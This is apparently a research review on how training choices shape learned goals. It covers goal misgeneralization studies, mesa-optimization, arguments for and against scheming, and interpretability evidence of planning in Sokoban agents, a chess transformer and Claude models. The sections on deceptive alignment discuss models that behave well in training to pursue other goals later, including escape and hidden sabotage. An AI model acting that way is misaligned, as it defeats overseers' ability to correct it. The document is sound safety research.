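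The final pretraining losses all fell within a 5% band, but accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. Only 15 of the 278 models reached 30%. Just two of those 15 were among the 27 models with the lowest pretraining loss, so low loss was little help in finding them. Most of the models that failed on mixed questions did well on questions like those in fine-tuning.

The researchers traced the difference to the models' internal map of the cities. When they trained two poor models to imitate the internal states of a good one, accuracy on mixed questions rose to 28% and 27%. Training them to imitate the good model's outputs left accuracy at about 7%, although their outputs became more like its outputs. In another test, pretraining never related the two groups of cities to each other, and fine-tuning on exactly the missing relations did not fix this in any of 25 runs.

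Yang and Park partly confirmed the result in Pythia, a family of small public language models with ten pretraining runs per size. The weakest 160-million-parameter model correctly answered 22% of two-step questions about invented people after ordinary fine-tuning, and 40% when it was also trained to match a stronger model's internal states. Whether the effect holds in much larger models is unknown. If it does, two models that look the same after pretraining could respond quite differently to the same safety training.

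### Changing only the seed

Fine-tuning also introduces randomness. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on ordinary test sentences stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%. But accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on pairs with the subject and object swapped, where "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor".

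All 100 models had started from the same pretrained weights, so pretraining had not determined which rule they would learn. Yang and Park found a possible explanation when they fine-tuned seven of their models with fourteen seeds each. The strong and weak models gave similar results with every seed, and only those near the borderline varied much. BERT may have been a borderline case here. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites a later finding that the BERT models that use grammar and those that match words lie in separate basins, which are regions of low loss with higher loss between them.

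Some networks never settle on a rule. In *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), language models could learn either a rule based on a sentence's grammatical hierarchy or one based on word order. Accuracy on familiar sentences was stable and similar across seeds. On unfamiliar sentences, some runs settled on one rule while others kept switching between the two during training. When a run keeps switching, the model's behaviour on unfamiliar sentences depends on when the developer stops training.

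### Changing the data

Zhang and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the data. They kept the optimizer and architecture fixed and trained one model on FineWeb, a collection of web pages, and others on academic papers or computer code. The gap in loss between these models never became constant. With C4, another collection of web text, the agreement rose for a time and then fell. Changing the data therefore changed which text the models predicted well, which neither a new optimizer nor a moderate change of architecture had done.

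In reinforcement learning, the data come from the environments in which an agent practises. Varying the coin's position in training corrected the CoinRun agents' tendency to ignore it. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* found that the larger the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin, the less often the agents ignored the coin in the test levels.

The training objective can affect which goal an agent learns, even when the available environments stay the same. Standard methods maximize an agent's average reward. An alternative is to minimize its worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the reward it gets and the best reward possible. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves, in an idealized setting, that maximizing average reward can leave an agent with the wrong goal, while minimizing worst-case regret cannot. In grid-world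 tests, regret-based methods were more robust than standard training, though they did not always find the policy that minimizes worst-case regret.

### Counting the goals agents learn

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents with one architecture and one reward to see how often the learned goal changed. In the first experiment, 100 agents that differed only in random seed learned to reach a yellow line in a small maze. The researchers then offered each agent a choice between a line of another colour and a yellow gem.

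Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, which suggests that they were following colour. When the line was green, many of the same agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem. This is probably because computers store yellow as a combination of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either channel. After the researchers removed the background textures and retrained the agents, the agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green line, and many showed no strong preference.

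Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still moving through the maze competently.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, varied the training history instead. They trained 108 maze agents to reach an object of a particular shape and colour, and most of these agents then learned a second target. The researchers tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects and gave each object a score such that

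P(A chosen over B) = σ(score(A) − score(B))

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Scores fitted to some of the pairs predicted which object the agent would favour in about 90% of the others. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences in situations that training had never covered.

These preferences depended on the order of training. An agent kept some of its preference for features of the first target even when the second target lacked them. If both targets shared a feature, such as shape, the agent preferred that feature more strongly and learned less about the new feature. Swapping the two stages could therefore substantially change its final preferences. This suggests that a goal a language model learns early in training might persist through later training, although maze agents are very different from language models.

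In Brown and Young's mazes, the agents tended to follow shape more than colour, which agrees with earlier work on convolutional networks. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents also used a convolutional network, but they followed colour channels. The mazes differed in their images and objects, and apparently this was enough to change which feature the agents followed. This gives designers reason to doubt general claims that one type of network leads to one type of goal.

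In these studies, "goal" describes an agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* requires that an agent keep its abilities in the new setting and score close to the best possible on some non-trivial task, which then counts as its goal. But Dorn et al., in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, found that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, often with no explanation for the choice.

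### Do architectures converge anyway?

If different architectures end up with much the same internal representations, choosing between them may have little effect on safety. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that models' representations become more alike across architectures as the models become more capable, even when they learn from different kinds of data. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence that representations converge "already overwhelming".

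How strong the convergence looks depends on the measure. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common choice, scores from 0 to 1 how similarly two networks arrange a whole set of inputs. Other measures compare only which inputs lie closest to each other. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) retested the convergence claim with a correction for chance similarity. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), larger models still agreed more about which inputs were neighbours in that test, but the rise in CKA largely disappeared. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) objects that the correction itself may have removed the rise, because it was applied to the highest score over many layers. It therefore remains unclear whether whole representations converge.

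Some of the similarity comes from the architecture. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found an average CKA similarity of 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between models with random weights. A high CKA score between two transformers is therefore weak evidence that they have learned the same things. The trained models were similar mainly in how they processed the input, and not in the later steps that produce a decision.

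*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that related concepts clustered together in three of the four models tested, but synonyms did so in only one. The paper suggests that convergence is real but depends on the architecture, and that in most of these models it reflects which words occur together in the training text more than shared meaning.

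The main question for safety is which goal a model pursues, and two models could differ on this even if they represent their inputs in the same way. For example, two CoinRun agents could have the same representations of the coin and the end of the level, yet one could head for the coin and the other for the end of the level.

### What a designer can rely on

A difference between architectures is certain to survive a change of optimizer, seed or data only if one architecture makes a structure impossible. Large differences in capacity may also survive, as the comparison between language models 768 and 64 units wide suggests. An architecture's preference for one structure over another is much less dependable. Learned starting weights removed many such preferences in Bencomo and colleagues' experiments, and the digit-and-pixel test shows that data and optimizer together can reverse a preference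 within a single architecture. A designer who relies on such a preference should therefore treat it as a property of the whole training process and measure it again after each stage.

There is even less evidence about goals. The language-model studies measured loss or accuracy. The two maze studies measured which goals agents pursued, but each used a single architecture, so they can't show whether a different one would have made the unwanted goals rarer. Neither study tested whether agents planned. A trained agent in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze needed about four steps to reach an object, and it might do that by reacting to each image without comparing routes.

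## Deciding what to disfavour: internal search and hidden goals

A designer who wants an architecture to make a dangerous structure rarer has to define that structure precisely. "Search" and "goal" are both vague terms, and a network can have one without the other, so a constraint that works against search may do nothing about a hidden goal.

### Search, heuristics, control and stored goals

Hubinger and colleagues call a trained network a learned optimizer, or mesa-optimizer, if it searches for options that score high on an objective it explicitly represents.

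People disagree about what counts as search. Hubinger told the podcast AXRP (2021) that optimization is "notoriously difficult to define". The forum post *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) defines search narrowly, as evaluating a number of candidates and returning the best one. The more candidates a process considers, the more search-like it is. AlphaZero, a game-playing system that examines tens of thousands of positions before it moves, is a clear case, though its engineers programmed the search by hand. In a reply to the post, John Wentworth defines search more broadly, as any general method that takes in a problem and returns a solution. People solving a hard problem may check only a few dozen possibilities and rely on analogies for the rest. This is search in Wentworth's sense but barely in the narrow one, so a constraint that stops a network from listing candidates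 might not stop it from solving problems.

A heuristic goes straight from a situation to an action without comparing alternatives. A few simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and large collections of heuristics can do much more. According to the 2022 post, AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, very likely doesn't compare many possible actions before choosing one.

Behaviour can also be goal-directed without search. A thermostat compares the current temperature with the desired one and turns the heating on or off, which engineers call control. It acts to reach a target without comparing alternative actions.

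Finally, a network can store a goal that affects its behaviour only in some situations. Hubinger and colleagues describe a robot on a small grid that is supposed to go to corner A but aims to reach corner B as often as possible. It gets five attempts, and training can change its objective after each of the first two attempts, but not later. If it goes to B on the first attempt, training redirects it to A for good, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two attempts, it can go to B on the remaining three. In their example the robot works this out for itself, but a network could also store the rule "A during training, B afterwards" and follow it without planning.

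This is a simple case of deceptive alignment, in which a network does well in training only because that serves some other objective. Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for it: the objective must extend beyond the next change to the weights, the network must have some model of what training selects for, and it must expect the threat of modification to end. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith calls a model a "schemer" if it does well in training in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs.

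| Safety concern | What the network needs | Would removing search prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| It finds extreme plans that nobody intended | Powerful search and an objective | Largely |
| It competently pursues the wrong target in new situations | Heuristics or control tied to the wrong feature | No |
| A particular cue sets off harmful behaviour | A stored response and a way to recognize the cue | No |
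| It behaves well in training for the sake of a later goal | A long-term goal, knowledge of training and a link between them | Only if it has to work out the link each time |

A system with both search and an objective may not pursue that objective coherently either. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for many operation plans, estimates each plan's chance of leading to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. They argue that with more candidates, the system would find plans that exploit errors in the estimate, such as having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate, rather than start blackmailing administrators to prevent lawsuits. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is enough to expect a coherent objective, but admit in a footnote that it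 may be neither necessary nor sufficient.

### What makes a learned optimizer likelier

Training can produce good behaviour either by preparing heuristics in advance or by building a search that works out what to do when the time comes. Hubinger and colleagues compare the two in a toy model. Suppose training can supply P bits of optimization, where each bit halves the set of policies still in the running, and suppose the task has N different situations that each need their own policy. Building a search that contributes x bits in every situation costs f(x) bits. Each situation then receives

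(P − f(x)) / N + x

In the model from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, training has P bits of optimisation power to divide among N situations. Without search, each situation receives P/N bits. Building a search procedure uses f(x) of the P bits but adds x bits in every situation, so search helps when Nx is greater than f(x). If a search adds 20 bits per situation and takes 100 bits to build, it helps when there are more than five situations. The paper calls the model's assumptions questionable, but the model shows why varied tasks might favour search. *Risks from Learned Optimization* suggests training many narrow systems instead of one general one.

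Developers who want a general system can't narrow the task, but they can change the network itself. Hubinger and colleagues list several properties of the network that could matter, and each suggests a design choice.

The first consideration is the range of algorithms an architecture can express, because a network can't learn a search that it can't represent. A table that learns a separate answer for every input will never be an optimizer, while a recurrent network can express many more algorithms. This suggests choosing an architecture that can express no more than the task requires. Even a network that can represent a search may not learn one, because training proceeds by small improvements and half a search procedure may be useless. The drawback of a less expressive network is that it may only be able to approximate the intended objective, so any optimizer that does form may have a worse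 goal.

Simplicity bias favours search if one search procedure can compactly replace many heuristics. Hubinger and colleagues count shared weights and sparse connections among the architectural sources of this bias. A designer who wanted to disfavour search would therefore share fewer weights and leave room for memorized rules, but engineers ordinarily rely on simplicity bias to get networks to generalize.

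Memory between steps lets a network save intermediate results and continue from them, which gives it more time for a complex computation. This suggests choosing a feedforward network that carries no hidden state from one step to the next. A looped transformer raises both concerns, since it reuses one set of weights and computes for longer.

A penalty on computation time has the opposite effect. It favours heuristics worked out in advance, during training, so a designer might choose a shallow network or penalise extra steps. Hubinger and colleagues call this a "double-edged sword", because a time penalty also favours goals that are quick to pursue over the intended one. They compare it with evolution. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. Avoiding pain is a different goal that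 is much quicker to pursue.

Designers can also write the optimization algorithm by hand, as with AlphaZero's tree search, and train the network only to evaluate positions or predict reward. The network then gains less from learning its own search, and engineers can train the objective directly. The learned objective may still be wrong outside the training data, and the system as a whole now certainly performs search.

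Hubinger and colleagues offered all of this as theory and ran no experiments, partly because they thought it would be hard to tell whether a given network was an optimizer.

### The simplicity argument

Models might learn to search because search can compress a long solution into a short program. Hubinger and colleagues imagine training a system to get through one long, complicated maze. A general procedure for solving any maze would be shorter than a list of every turn in this one. If training favours short programs strongly enough, it might therefore produce a solver for all mazes after training on only one.

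A similar argument applies to the solver's goal. More than one goal usually fits the training behaviour, as with the agent trained on red doors, and Hubinger and colleagues expect several unintended goals to be simpler than the intended one. If training favours simple programs, it may produce a short search with a simple, unintended goal.

"Simple" here refers to program length, whereas the experiments on randomly drawn networks measured the complexity of a function's outputs. Carlsmith suggests a third measure, the number of parameters a network uses to encode an algorithm, because parameters are a resource that training has to allocate.

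On this measure, the advantage of a simple goal looks tiny. A capable model needs concepts such as honesty and reward to understand its situation, whatever its goal is, so it may need only a pointer to one of them to pursue it. Carlsmith supposes that a model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a million billion. Fifty bits are enough to label each one, so at one parameter per bit, a simpler goal would save at most about 50 parameters out of a trillion. This is a toy estimate, and nobody knows whether networks store goals as pointers, but it suggests that a preference for short programs would have to be extremely strong for a goal's length to determine which goal the model learns.

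### The speed argument

The opposing argument is that scheming wastes computation. Christiano (2018), in *Open question*, considered a predictor that contains a "daemon", an agent that predicts well only because this serves its own ends. If the daemon has to reason about whether to predict well, a smaller system could skip that reasoning and simply predict well, and it would never decide to predict badly. Christiano suspected that the fastest solution to any problem would contain no daemon, but thought nearly all realistic learning also involves a strong bias towards simplicity.

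Carlsmith estimates how much computation scheming would take in a network with 1,000 layers that performs up to 10,000 steps in sequence. A schemer has to reason from its long-term goal to the conclusion that it should do well in training. If this takes ten steps, it uses about 0.1% of the available computation. A schemer's goal can be simpler to represent, but even a generous estimate of the saving is a million parameters, or 0.0001% of a trillion-parameter model. Looking for chances to escape and covering up sabotage would take more computation.

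Carlsmith thinks the loss of speed probably outweighs the gain in simplicity, though either could be too small to affect training. The two also aren't directly comparable, because one is a percentage of computation and the other is a percentage of parameters. The estimate also assumes that the reasoning delays useful work, but a network might do both in parallel, or store the conclusion instead of working it out again.

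Ordinary training also doesn't reward speed in itself. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* points out that gradient descent keeps time and memory fixed. An ordinary transformer runs all its layers for every token, however easy the token is, so training penalises the reasoning only if it displaces computation that would have improved the answer.

### How meta-learning defeats a time penalty

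If scheming wastes computation, a designer might hope to rule it out by penalizing computation heavily enough. In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, Hubinger (2019) tests this in the extreme case where training finds the smallest possible Boolean circuit for a task. A Boolean circuit is a set of simple logic gates wired together without loops. Hubinger calls a circuit deceptive if it produces a specified kind of harmful behaviour in some situation, whether or not it has a goal of its own.

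The argument goes as follows:

1. Take a set of tasks that the smallest circuit solves by learning a policy and then running it. One such task might be to classify an image according to a supplied set of training examples. A lookup table could handle a few of these tasks, but it grows with every new one, while a learning procedure stays the same size.
2. Suppose that on at least one of the tasks, the policy it learns is deceptive. The circuit contains the cheapest way to find a policy, which may not find the cheapest policy. It might look for simple policies, for example, and end up with a simple but deceptive one.
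3. Combine the tasks into a single large task. Each run begins in one of the original tasks and stays there.
4. A circuit's score on the combined task is its average score on the original tasks. The smallest circuit that reaches a given score is therefore the same in both cases.
5. This circuit runs the deceptive policy whenever it gets the task from step 2. There is thus a single task whose smallest solution is deceptive.

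This kind of meta-learning, in which the circuit learns a policy for each task, defeats the penalty. The penalty applies only to the circuit as a whole, and nothing makes the circuit apply the same penalty when it chooses a policy. Hubinger calls this the problem of "forwarding the guarantee".

Steps 3 to 5 are sound but prove little on their own because, as a commenter noted, they would work equally well if deception were replaced with any other property. The argument therefore depends on the first two steps. Another commenter doubted the first, arguing that people use machine learning because they can't write down a direct solution, but that such a solution would be faster if it existed, and the smallest circuit could be built around it. Hubinger replied with the example of finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function. For a large enough collection of such functions, it is hard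 to see what would beat a learning algorithm like gradient descent.

Hubinger concludes that a time penalty can't guarantee safety by itself but might be part of a solution. In a network that can't loop or write out its reasoning, a hard limit on depth has the advantage over a penalty of restricting both the learned policy and the procedure that found it, because both have to run in the same forward pass.

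### Would training build a search at all?

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* rejects the premise that search is the most computationally efficient way to do modern tasks. Human programmers usually care more about keeping a program short than about how long it runs, and with unlimited computing time the shortest program is often a search. Training a network, by contrast, might have to find the best use of 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications per step and a small amount of working memory. Any computation used to compare candidates is then unavailable for running better heuristics.

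The post allows that training might still produce control, and that search could beat heuristics in tasks such as randomized mazes, which have few regularities to exploit. A fixed budget of steps is also a weaker objection to search once a model can write out its reasoning or loop, because it can then spend many more steps on a problem. The post reports no experiments, but researchers have since directly studied the separate question of whether trained networks do search.

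There might also be no clear line between learned search and the rest of a model's computation. A plain transformer can't run the same layer twice in one forward pass, so a textbook tree search would need copies of the search machinery in many layers. It may be more efficient to mix bits of search with learned shortcuts, much as a strong chess player thinks through some moves and rejects others at a glance. Engineers would then have no separate search module to find and remove. The amount of search could also grow gradually as models improved, with no obvious point at which to raise an alarm. Recurrence would weaken this argument, since a loop can apply the same step repeatedly with a single set of weights.

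Goals may be just as entangled. Carlsmith contrasts "clean" goal-directedness, where a network has a separate goal that training could swap for another, with a "messy" kind that emerges from many local habits and impulses. Someone who loves animals might work on a factory farm to earn money for animal charities, but would probably do the job worse than someone who enjoys it. A model with an ulterior goal could have a similar disadvantage in training. Carlsmith finds this argument interesting but speculative.

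Carlsmith also suggests that scheming may require a cleaner kind of goal-directedness than being a helpful assistant does. An assistant can rely largely on good habits, but a schemer must be able to drop those habits when they no longer serve its goal, so at least part of its behaviour has to depend on explicit reasoning. If this is right, limits on hidden reasoning should hinder scheming more than they hinder ordinary helpfulness.

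### What counting goals can establish

People use the counting argument to try to predict hidden goals without knowing how training selects among them. Many long-term goals would give a model a reason to perform well in training, while relatively few goals lead to good performance without scheming. If training were equally likely to produce any model that performs well, the result would most likely be a schemer.

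Carlsmith doesn't accept this strict version. People build working cars even though almost every arrangement of car parts fails to make one. Even if there were 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every other goal, a hundred training steps that each halved the possibilities could offset that ratio. Carlsmith relies on a looser version: there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so scheming deserves substantial weight unless there is a good reason to think that training avoids them. Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a coherently goal-directed model that is somewhat better than human, understands its situation and has had standard training on long real-world tasks.

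Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. They argue that the reasoning used to predict scheming would also prove that neural networks can't generalize. In one experiment they cite, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples, although almost every function that fits those examples gets most of the other sums, about 100 million of them, wrong.

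They blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to all outcomes when there is no reason to favour any. The forum post *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to explain the difficulty. If you draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then pick a random chord (a straight line across the circle), the chance that the chord is longer than the triangle's sides depends on how you pick it. The chance is 1/3 if you pick the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if you pick its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if you pick its midpoint at random from the whole circle. Goals have the same problem, because counting descriptions of goals may give a different answer from counting settings of the weights.

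The addition example defeats a count that treats all functions as equal, but not a weighted one. A comment on Belrose and Pope's essay argues that counting and simplicity amount to the same thing, because a function with a short description leaves more bits free to vary, so more settings of the network's weights produce it. Such a count can explain why networks learn addition and still favour an unintended goal if that goal is simpler. But nobody has measured how much weight each goal should get in the count, so counting can't justify a figure of 25%, and its failure can't justify 0.1%.

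Belrose and Pope also give two reasons that concern the network itself. They describe modern deep networks as ensembles of shallower ones, which would make long chains of if-then reasoning hard to implement. They also note that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the input changes, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. The first reason is weaker when a model can reason in text. The second depends on how the network represents the cues, since a small difference in the input may become a large one after several layers.

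Their deeper objection is that a goal is only a way of describing a pattern of behaviour, so there is no inner goal to count. If they are right, a designer would need to constrain behaviour in unusual situations, and a rule such as "do A during training and B afterwards" would be just as dangerous whether we called it a goal or a pattern of behaviour.

### Search needs steps, a stored goal needs bits

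Search and stored goals need very different things from an architecture. To plan, a network has to generate options, predict their results and compare them, and it often can't evaluate one move until it knows the result of the previous one. This takes many sequential steps, and complexity theory gives reasons to think that a shallow network can't solve some planning problems.

A goal mainly needs storage. By Carlsmith's toy estimate, 50 bits could be enough to point to one, so no limit on a network's size could exclude a goal without ruining the network. A schemer may not even need to repeat the ten steps of reasoning that lead it to behave well in training. Carlsmith notes that a model could store the conclusion, which would take up space instead of time. Training might also keep the stored habit of behaving well and discard the goal that produced it.

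A limit on depth or loops therefore restricts search but has little effect on a stored goal. It could still restrict how a model pursues that goal, because a model that can't plan internally has to rely on stored rules or write its plan down. It offers little protection when the harmful behaviour is a stored response to a cue, since recognizing the cue and responding may take only a few steps.

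## Where search and goals have been found in trained networks

Networks both with and without internal loops have learned to plan. The clearest case is a small recurrent network that plays a puzzle game, but researchers have also found plans in feedforward networks trained on the same game, in a chess transformer and in Anthropic's Claude language models. The strongest evidence for hidden goals comes from models that researchers trained to have them.

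Most of these findings rest on probes, activation patching, and ablation. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a fact, such as a future move, from a network's internal numbers. Because a probe can succeed even if the network never uses the information, researchers also intervene. In activation patching, they replace some of the internal numbers with those from a run on a different input and see how the output changes. In ablation, they remove information, usually by setting numbers to zero. A successful intervention shows that the network uses the information, but not that the network arrived at it by comparing options.

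### Recurrent agents that plan in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a small walled grid until every box is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained agents on this game by rewarding results, without giving them a planning algorithm or a model of the rules. Their best design was the DRC, a stack of convolutional layers with memory that runs several times before each move. DRC(3,3) has three layers and runs them three times, so each move gets nine layers of computation in sequence. It also carries its memory over to the next move.

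After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of test levels. A large ResNet (a feedforward network with residual connections) solved 96%, and a plain convolutional network solved 92%. Three designs with planning machinery built into their layout solved 84%, 57% and 56%. Loops alone were not enough to match DRC(3,3), since a network with the same number of layers and repeats, but a flat memory not laid out like the board, solved only 74%.

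Guez and colleagues also made the trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The extra computation improved the DRC's results on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%, but it didn't help a network with flat memory. A planner should benefit from extra computation, though a complicated set of heuristics might produce the same result.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a DRC(3,3) agent that solved 97.3% of unseen levels. Each layer of its memory holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. One probe predicted from those 32 numbers whether the agent would push a box off that square later in the level, and in which direction. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. Each probe had only 160 weights, too few to solve the puzzle itself,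 and probes given the raw board instead did far worse.

The predictions, drawn as arrows over the whole board, formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels, an obvious but impossible route appeared first and a longer one replaced it. When the agent had to wait five steps, which gave it 15 more runs through its layers, the predicted routes matched its later behaviour more and more closely.

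To test whether the agent used these routes, Bush and colleagues built two sets of 200 levels, one for changing the agent's own planned route and one for changing a box's. Every level had a short route and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its pattern for the correct direction to the start of the long one. The agent switched to the long route in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on the layer, when they changed its own planned route, and in 56% to 81% when they changed a box's. Random patterns of similar size also worked in about 30% of levels for most layers, so not all of the effect came from the plan.

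The researchers also tested whether the agent instead stores a list of its first action, second action and so on. Probes for such a list did only slightly better than probes given the raw board.

A separate group, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), worked with harder levels in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. They trained a DRC(3,3) with 1.29 million weights. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. Editing the planned direction of a box changed the agent's action to match in 49% of cases on average. The rate rose to 82.5% when they counted a case as a success if the edit worked for any alternative direction that did not lead to an obvious dead end.

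Waiting gives the agent time to improve its plan. It sometimes walks in a circle before it touches a box, although every step reduces its reward. Its plan improved about 60% faster during these circles than at comparable moments, and forcing it to wait six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. Training had evidently taught the agent to delay until its plan was better. An agent with memory can therefore get around a limit on computation per move by taking extra moves.

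### How the Sokoban network builds a plan

In a second paper, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of the algorithm in the network's weights. The memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square. Fifty-nine of them store the plan. A high number in a "right" channel, for example, means that a box on that square will go right. The plan develops as follows:

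1. Filters that read the board place short path segments next to the boxes and targets.
2. On each run through the layers, other filters extend the segments, forward from boxes and backward from targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. These spread back along a blocked segment and erase it, which leaves room for another route.
4. Where two routes leave the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

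When the researchers erased what the 59 plan channels had carried over from the previous step, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they erased the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they erased a random 37 of the plan channels. Without the filters that make routes suppress each other, both routes stayed active. After the researchers strengthened the extension filters by a factor of 1.4, the agent solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. They found the main components in four other networks trained from different seeds.

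Whether this is search depends on the definition. The 2024 paper concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans, evaluate them and pick the best. It found no stored value for each plan, and the levels where extra thinking time helped most were not those where A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine the most positions. The 2025 paper concluded that the network is a learned optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, and treated the strength of each path as that path's value.

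These values are crude because the path strengths don't depend on length, even though each step reduces the reward in training. Short routes have an advantage only because they connect to a target sooner. Routes compete, but nothing seems to score complete plans by predicted reward, so this is a borderline case on the narrow definition. It is a fairly clear case on the broader definition, a general method for getting from a problem to a solution.

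### The same puzzle without loops

Taufeeque and Quirke's team also trained a ResNet with nine blocks and no memory. A probe that read all the network's layers predicted box moves 50 steps ahead with about 80% accuracy. The network formed its plan over the early and middle layers. It computed the plan from scratch on every move, so waiting did not improve the plan.

After the same two billion training steps, the ResNet solved 59.4% of medium-difficulty levels and the DRC 76.6%, although the ResNet had more than twice as many weights. On easier levels, the ResNet solved 97.9% and the DRC 99.3%.

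Bush and colleagues found similar signs in a ResNet with 24 blocks. Probes for box movements improved until about the tenth block, and probes for the agent's movements until about the sixteenth, as if the network first computed where the boxes should go. Interventions could steer this agent too, but they worked best at the first block, where the probes were less accurate than in later blocks. Bush and colleagues suggest that a plan is easiest to change before later layers refine it, but they describe the ResNet results as preliminary.

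Other experiments varied the depth and the number of repeats while keeping memory between moves. Bush and colleagues compared a network with one layer that ran nine times per move to a network with nine different layers that each ran once. Both allow nine layers of consecutive computation, but after 100 million training steps the one-layer network solved 84.9% of unseen levels and the nine-layer network solved 94.2%. The amount of consecutive computation was therefore not the only thing that mattered, and the nine-layer network also has far more weights. Using probes, the researchers found plans in both networks.

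The smallest network in the 2024 paper had only one recurrent layer that ran once per move, which weakened its planning but didn't remove it. Its plan was still readable and still improved while the agent waited, but it was less accurate, especially for distant moves.

### Look-ahead in a chess transformer

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that normally combines a neural network with a handwritten search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone, a transformer that chooses a move in one forward pass. They selected puzzles that have a single best line of play and would be hard to solve without considering later moves.

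Three results suggested that the network looks ahead. Replacing its internal numbers for squares where later moves would land had an unusually large effect on its choice of move. Ablation showed that some attention heads, the units that move information between positions, carried information between the squares of earlier and later moves. A probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they could not tell whether the network compares several. They also caution that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly.

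*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the range of observed look-ahead to seven moves and found evidence that the network considers more than one line of play. Similar mechanisms handled moves at different distances, but the behaviour varied greatly from one position to another. These findings suggest that Leela's behaviour is closer to search in the narrow sense. Clear proof would require showing that the network assigns values to the competing lines and uses those values to choose between them.

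A network can also look ahead but not play the move it finds. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' analyses on "forgotten" puzzles, in which the network finds the right move in its middle layers and then discards it. The paper concludes that learned preferences for certain moves override the look-ahead. A network that fails a planning test may therefore still contain a mechanism for planning, so poor performance is weak evidence that an architecture has prevented search.

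### Planned rhymes and unwritten steps in language models

Language models write one token at a time, but they can choose a later word before they reach it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how internal features, patterns of activity that stand for particular concepts, affect one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model had to rhyme with a line ending in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" became active before the second line began. The researchers had expected the model to write word by word and look for a rhyme when it reached the end, according to Anthropic's summary for general readers. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model ended the line with "habit", and when they inserted one for "green", it ended the line with "green".

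A later Anthropic paper from July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found planned rhymes with a different method, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The method, called the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an internal state makes the model likely to write, now or later. For each layer ℓ, the researchers computed

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

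Here h_ℓ,t is the model's internal state, a list of numbers, at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the state at the last layer for the same or a later token. The derivative measures how a small change in the first affects the second, and E averages this over tokens and a thousand prompts. Multiplying an internal state by J_ℓ and applying the model's usual output step produces a ranked list of words. The researchers can also swap one word for another in the internal state without changing the rest of it.

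Researchers gave the model a first line that ended in "night". At the start of the second line, the lens showed "fight", and the model ended the line with "coming fight". When they replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended with "morning light" instead. The replacement also changed the word before the rhyme, so the planned rhyme was already affecting the words that led up to it.

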